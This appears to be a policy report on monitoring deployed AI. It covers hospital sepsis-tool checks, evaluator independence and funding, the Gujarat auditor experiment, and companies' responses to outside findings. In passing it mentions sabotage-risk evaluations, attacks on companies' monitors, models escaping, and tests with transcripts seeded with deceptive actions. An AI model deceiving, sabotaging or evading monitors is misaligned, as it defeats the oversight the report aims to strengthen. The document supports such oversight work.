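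Newer tools have spread faster than the evidence about how hospitals monitor them. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most commonly software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Their study doesn't cover monitoring. The University of California, San Francisco reports in *IMPACC Monitoring* that it has piloted system-wide monitoring measures on such software, but the Institute for Healthcare Improvement says most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

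Suppliers often don't plan to monitor their AI tools after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for post-release surveillance.

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future updates for the agency to approve in advance. The plan specifies what will trigger retraining, which data the manufacturer will use and how well the model must perform. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the planned updates without a new review of each one, but it has to set its standards before anything goes wrong. *Evaluation and Monitoring* notes that the FDA's broader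 guidance on monitoring devices throughout their lives was still a draft in early 2025.

Section 1557, a federal anti-discrimination rule, gives hospitals a separate duty to identify and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use. This duty covers only one way a tool can fail. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review, lists monitoring after installation among four critical gaps in US regulation. In Europe, Article 72 of the AI Act will place a continuing duty to monitor on suppliers.

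### How often to check

Suppose a sepsis alarm has been catching 80% of cases, and a change in the hospital's laboratory cuts this to 70%. The hospital treats 50 sepsis patients a month. Only these patients help to measure sensitivity, however many others the tool scores. When each case is either caught or missed, the standard error that AISI calculates for its test scores takes this form:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

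Here p is the usual sensitivity, 0.80, and n is the number of sepsis cases. In this table, the hospital investigates whenever the measured sensitivity is more than two standard errors below 0.80.

| | Monthly check | Quarterly check |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 50 | 150 |
| Standard error | 5.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Size of the 10-point drop | 1.8 standard errors | 3.1 standard errors |
| The hospital investigates if the tool catches | 34 cases or fewer | 110 cases or fewer |
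| Chance of detecting the drop | 43% | 84% |
| Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | 3% | 3% |

A single monthly check would probably miss the drop. If the drop happened at the start of the quarter, three monthly checks would detect it about 82% of the time. That is nearly as often as one quarterly check, and sometimes two months earlier, but the chance of at least one false alarm during the quarter would rise to 9%. A hospital can use both monthly and quarterly checks. A bad month could prompt staff to read some patients' records by hand, and a bad quarter could prompt the hospital to suspend or retrain the tool.

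The right interval between checks depends on the number of cases. Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months of the 2026 study, so the same drop would be about 4.6 standard errors in a single month of its data. A rural hospital with five cases a month would need ten months to collect 50. Small hospitals therefore have a statistical disadvantage as well as fewer staff. Large hospitals have the same difficulty with small groups of patients. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends checking accuracy for each demographic group every month, but for a group with five cases the result would be mostly noise.

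Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for whether the incoming data have changed and whether performance has worsened. The first test doesn't require outcomes, so it can use data from every patient. It could run daily and quickly detect that a laboratory feed had switched units. But a change in the data doesn't always harm accuracy, so the second test is still necessary.

Hospitals could also combine their evidence. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a simulated service for radiology AI at two sites in Britain's National Health Service. The sites shared monitoring results but kept patient data on site. The service tracked how often people agreed with the AI, which is much quicker than waiting for confirmed diagnoses. But agreement also rises when doctors stop questioning the tool.

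### How far this carries to general-purpose AI

A sepsis alarm makes one kind of prediction, and the hospital soon learns whether each prediction was right. A language model in the same hospital might summarise records, translate instructions and answer questions. Kellogg and colleagues think monitoring every task separately would be impractical and would miss faults that the tasks share, so they propose grouping tasks by the ability each relies on.

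In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information, but too rarely to reveal a pattern in any one task. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the model leaves out information when the input is too long, so it shortens the input for all three tasks. Combining tasks reduces the standard error, as combining months does, but it helps only if the errors have a common cause.

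Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error in a summary. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that another AI model could screen the output and people could review the cases it flags. They warn that hospitals must validate the screening model too. This is sensible, because automated scores often differed from human ones in the government institutes' joint tests.

Outside hospitals, harm may build up over months without any single event to count. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes monitoring modelled on drug safety, where companies and regulators keep looking for side effects after approval because trials miss some of them. Independent evaluators would watch for growing dependence on chatbots, loss of human contact and loss of skills. They would compare users with others at the same stage of life, since longer sessions might be healthy for an adult but a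 sign of dependence in a teenager. Findings would go to the company, its regulator and national cybersecurity bodies, depending on severity.

The proposal is unclear about what should trigger action. Williams and Scurrell want severity to matter more than the number of incidents, so one serious case could prompt a response when many mild ones would not. They also want regulators to add up mild signals to notice slow harms early. The second rule suits these harms better, because each long evening with a chatbot looks trivial by itself.

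Evidence of harm from chatbots is also harder to assemble than evidence from a hospital, which has both the sepsis score and the patient's later diagnosis. A chatbot company has the conversations but usually doesn't know whether a user later lost friends or failed an exam. A school or doctor might know that but wouldn't have the conversations. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that the effects of AI are hard to separate from everything else in a person's life, that differences between age groups may be differences between generations, and that their categories of vulnerability still need testing. Their monitoring could produce useful warnings, but probably not a rate of harm as trustworthy as a hospital's count of missed sepsis cases.

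Randomised trials would help identify causes. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) proposes combining them with pilot tests, quality checks and continuing measurement. For example, a school district could give an AI tutor to half its schools, chosen at random, for a year, then compare the two groups' results in exams taken without the tutor. The district would have to plan the trial before every school had the tutor.

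Ho and colleagues argue that US public law already provides much of the authority for ongoing evaluation, through rules on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and government purchasing. The White House budget office tells federal agencies to "measure, monitor, and evaluate" their AI and forbids contracts that would prevent this. These instructions are easier to change than a statute, though the Trump administration kept much of the testing its predecessor had required.

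Private buyers have to negotiate the same right for themselves. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly accepted a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product, but got the clause removed at the last minute. A hospital that had signed such a clause with Epic could not have published the Michigan study without breaking its contract.

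## Who pays, who can compel action, and whether findings change anything

A hospital that evaluates an AI tool can switch it off if it fails. Most other evaluators need someone else's permission or money to do their work, and few can make anyone act on what they find.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | How long it lasts | Who can block publication | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
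| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Since October 2026, promised as ongoing | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact | Nobody, on the published terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing | Six weeks | OpenAI, for results on internal-only models | Nobody, though a board committee sees the full findings |
| UK AISI | The government, but developers decide on early access | Taxpayers | Permanent | The government | Nobody |
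| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | Yearly from 2028 | Nobody, but the developer can redact | Nobody, though the attorney general can seek a fine |
| EU AI Office | The Commission | Public funds | Permanent office, separate evaluations | The Commission | The developer, if the Commission orders it to |
| Bank examiners | The regulator | Often the banks, through fees | Permanent | The regulator, which keeps findings secret | The bank |
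| Nuclear inspectors | The NRC | Mostly plant operators, through fees | Permanent | The NRC, which posts results online | The plant operator |
| Hospital monitoring | The hospital | The hospital | As long as the tool is in use | The hospital, or the supplier if the contract forbids publication | The hospital |

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Illinois will require an audit but let developers choose the auditor. Evaluators can choose which models to evaluate only when the models are public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its recent evaluations of Claude and GPT models as partnerships, but its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. METR could not evaluate a model that only a developer's staff can use without the developer's involvement.

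Developers have given up some control over publication. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October terms, which allow redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Its November report on the pace of research came under a broader rule, so its next report will be a better test of whether the narrower categories leave readers more evidence.

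In the last column, a company has to respond only where a government employs or appoints the evaluator. But a law could also require a company to respond to a non-profit's findings.

### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The best evidence on how an auditor's terms of engagement affect its reports comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

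Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). These prices were below the cost of taking and analysing the readings at most plants, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

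The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to hire a private auditor. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
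- From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the agency's.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies made surprise visits to a random sample of these plants so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings there too.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably looked more believable than very low ones. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a fall of about 80%. Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the independent readings on average, and the new system closed only 50% to 70% of that gap.

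Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in the auditors' terms, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, according to an independent survey about six months after the last audit visit. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and an honest report would expose them to those penalties.

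The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system got all four changes together. Auditors were randomly assigned, so a plant couldn't dismiss one for being honest. Spot checks could expose a false reading. The higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator took away their certificates. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself in the second year, but that evidence did not come from a randomized comparison. To separate the effects properly, they would have needed groups of plants that received only some of the changes.

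An AI evaluator that stops taking the company's money but changes nothing else has therefore copied only one part of the package. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic can still decide not to invite it back, and nobody routinely repeats a random fifth of its measurements.

Spot checks would be the hardest part to copy. A second team can measure the waste water from the same pipe, but no instrument can confirm METR's judgement that the risk of sabotage is "very low". Another evaluator could still repeat some of the underlying work, such as by rerunning a random sample of attacks on a company's monitors or scoring some of the same transcripts without seeing the original scores. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries.

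### Making companies pay without letting them choose

Companies can pay for evaluation without choosing who does it. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that would make developers pay into a common fund. They cite credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning against letting developers choose the evaluators they pay. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on ratings that badly understated the risk of subprime mortgages.

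Each developer would pay an evaluation fee in advance, based on how much work its models were likely to require, given how often they changed and how complex they were to assess. A fund administrator would collect the fees, and neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing the fund. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check the accounts every year.

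There are American precedents for charging companies for oversight. Public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their financial auditors. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and the agency still decides whether a drug is safe to sell. Kalkar and colleagues think AI developers should pay too, because they create the risk, profit from it and know the most about it.

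The administrator would divide the money among five budgets. Four would cover evaluations, shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration. The fifth would be a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, responding to incidents and testing whether a fix worked. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve could pay for something like Gujarat's spot checks.

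To win an assignment, an evaluator would submit a plan stating what it would test, how, and what access it needed. A committee would first reject any bidder without the necessary expertise, staff or security, then compare prices. If three organisations bid to test a developer's monitors and nobody at the cheapest had ever attacked a monitor, the committee would drop that bid before considering its price. If the other two were both good enough, it could alternate between them or pick one by open competition. The developer could object that a bidder had a conflict of interest or lacked a skill, but it couldn't pick the bidder it preferred. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants could choose an auditor who charged too little to do the job.

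Evaluators would be paid at milestones, such as handing over the evidence and submitting the final report. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator would not see the findings, so it couldn't reward the ones it preferred. This is more cautious than Gujarat's accuracy bonus, probably rightly, because there is rarely a known correct result for frontier AI from which to calculate a bonus.

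Voluntary funding is weaker than compulsory funding. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, through a trust that started with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on Meta for more. The US government and vehicle makers both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees review the institute's research so that its sponsors don't judge it.

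The proposal has practical problems. Rotation requires several qualified evaluators for each job, and there may be only one or two for the hardest work on frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues admit that many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. Their proposed ban on selling advice to a company under evaluation would deter consulting firms, which have many of the staff needed to expand the field. Even so, the proposal addresses the company's power to choose its evaluator, which a larger donation to METR would not. Anthropic would find it awkward to oppose such a fund after saying it would prefer one to paying Accenture directly.

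### Donors, and the charge of a shared ideology

METR refuses fees from AI companies and donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier companies. The rule on employees excludes potentially large donations, because some of them are rich and worry about AI risk. METR's listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and several pooled philanthropic funds. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

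Donors don't gain from a favourable report on Claude, so their conflict of interest is much milder than the one a fee creates. But donors decide which dangers get attention, and there are few of them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several companies' documents, and their funding was more concentrated than chance would explain. Some of it came from developers whose models these evaluators had helped evaluate. The study could count only funding that organisations had disclosed.

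According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI about $26 million in 2026. A funder of that size could influence which subjects an organisation studies without asking for a particular result.

Critics also object to the evaluators' beliefs and connections. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee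 left to work at METR.

A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well placed to evaluate models. The spokesperson's point about timing is a good answer for the Hugging Face report, but it doesn't address METR's new work at OpenAI, because a committee under the same board oversees the company's safety. Christiano could step aside from decisions involving METR.

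The two accusations describe biases in different directions. Someone who believes AI might destroy humanity will probably see more danger, while someone with friends at Anthropic may go easy on the company. These biases could cancel out in a report's conclusion, but both would lead evaluators to focus on the risks their social circle discusses most. For example, a team that worries mainly about models escaping could do honest work for years without ever testing whether a chatbot harms teenagers.

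Replacing these evaluators with commercial ones would introduce other biases. Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, evaluates AI for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would replace friendly reviewers with competitors.

Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators can hold beliefs and still be neutral, provided they don't let those beliefs settle the result in advance. They recommend borrowing from forensic science, where laboratories test their own analysts. For example, an oversight body could slip transcripts with a known number of deceptive actions into an evaluator's ordinary work and see how many of those actions the evaluator reports. This would be a better check on bias than asking evaluators about their politics. It wouldn't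 reveal which subjects they had neglected, so developers would still need evaluators from several backgrounds.

### How companies responded to 179 serious findings

An honest and well-funded evaluator may still have no effect. The Belfer Center at Harvard examined what companies did after outsiders reported problems with their models. Its researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

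| Step | Findings left |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Unfavourable test results about a named model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

A company's response counted only if it described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and publicly linked that measure to the finding. By this standard, 86% of the significant findings got no adequate response. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

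The standard is demanding enough to miss real fixes. If a university group reported in May that a chatbot gives useful help with a nerve agent, and the company added a filter in June without saying why, the study would record no response, even though the model had become safer. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about such fixes, since crediting an outsider amounts to admitting that their own tests missed something. The public record also can't show whether a company already knew about a problem, or whether the measures it announced worked. Companies had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

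The sample excludes some influential work, including findings about unnamed models, such as the anonymous results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and private reports like those METR wrote for four companies. Most embedded assessments began too late to be included. Stephen Casper, the first author listed, had also publicly called for stronger terms for evaluators. With these limits, the 86% is still good evidence that outsiders, including customers deciding whether to trust a model, usually can't tell whether a company acted, but it can't be read as the share of warnings that companies ignored.

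The study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. Follow-up might be the easiest to introduce, since a company could immediately start publishing a list of outside findings and what it did about each.

### Publicity, contracts, boards and law

Evaluators who can't give orders rely mainly on publicity. In the clearest result of METR's work, Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR then withdrew several objections. The revision gave the public better information, but it doesn't show that the model became safer. Publicity also works slowly when customers don't act on it, as with Epic's original sepsis model. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety group SaferAI, told Curi that public transparency is important but that relying on companies'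 goodwill is not enough.

The contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly cover what evaluators can see and say. The published terms don't require either developer to fix anything, though a contract could. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for licensed verifiers in which the company answers each finding, the evaluator tests the fix and checks that it hasn't caused new faults, and unresolved problems stay on the record. A developer and a non-profit could agree to the same procedure now. Buyers have stronger contractual power because they can stop paying.

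A board can overrule executives without waiting for a new law. At OpenAI, a board-level committee will receive Transluce's full findings. No board has yet publicly changed a decision about a frontier model because of an embedded evaluator, but Transluce's assessment started only this month, so this is not evidence that reporting to a board has failed. But if the committee receives a serious finding and never says what it did, outsiders will be in the same position as the Belfer Center's researchers.

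Bank regulators, nuclear regulators and the European Commission can compel action by law. The Trump administration prefers to let the industry police itself. A White House official told Curi that if companies thought the situation was so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

Regulators also need reports they trust to use their legal powers effectively. Gujarat's regulator could already close plants for breaking pollution rules, but before the experiment it treated most audits as a formality because it thought they were inaccurate. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up. Illinois is about to require audits by firms that developers choose and pay, with no spot checks and no limit on rehiring the same firm. These rules are close to the system that failed in Gujarat, and looser in one respect. The European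 rules are closer to Gujarat's reformed system because the Commission can appoint its own experts and punish developers, but so far the Commission has only sent requests for information.
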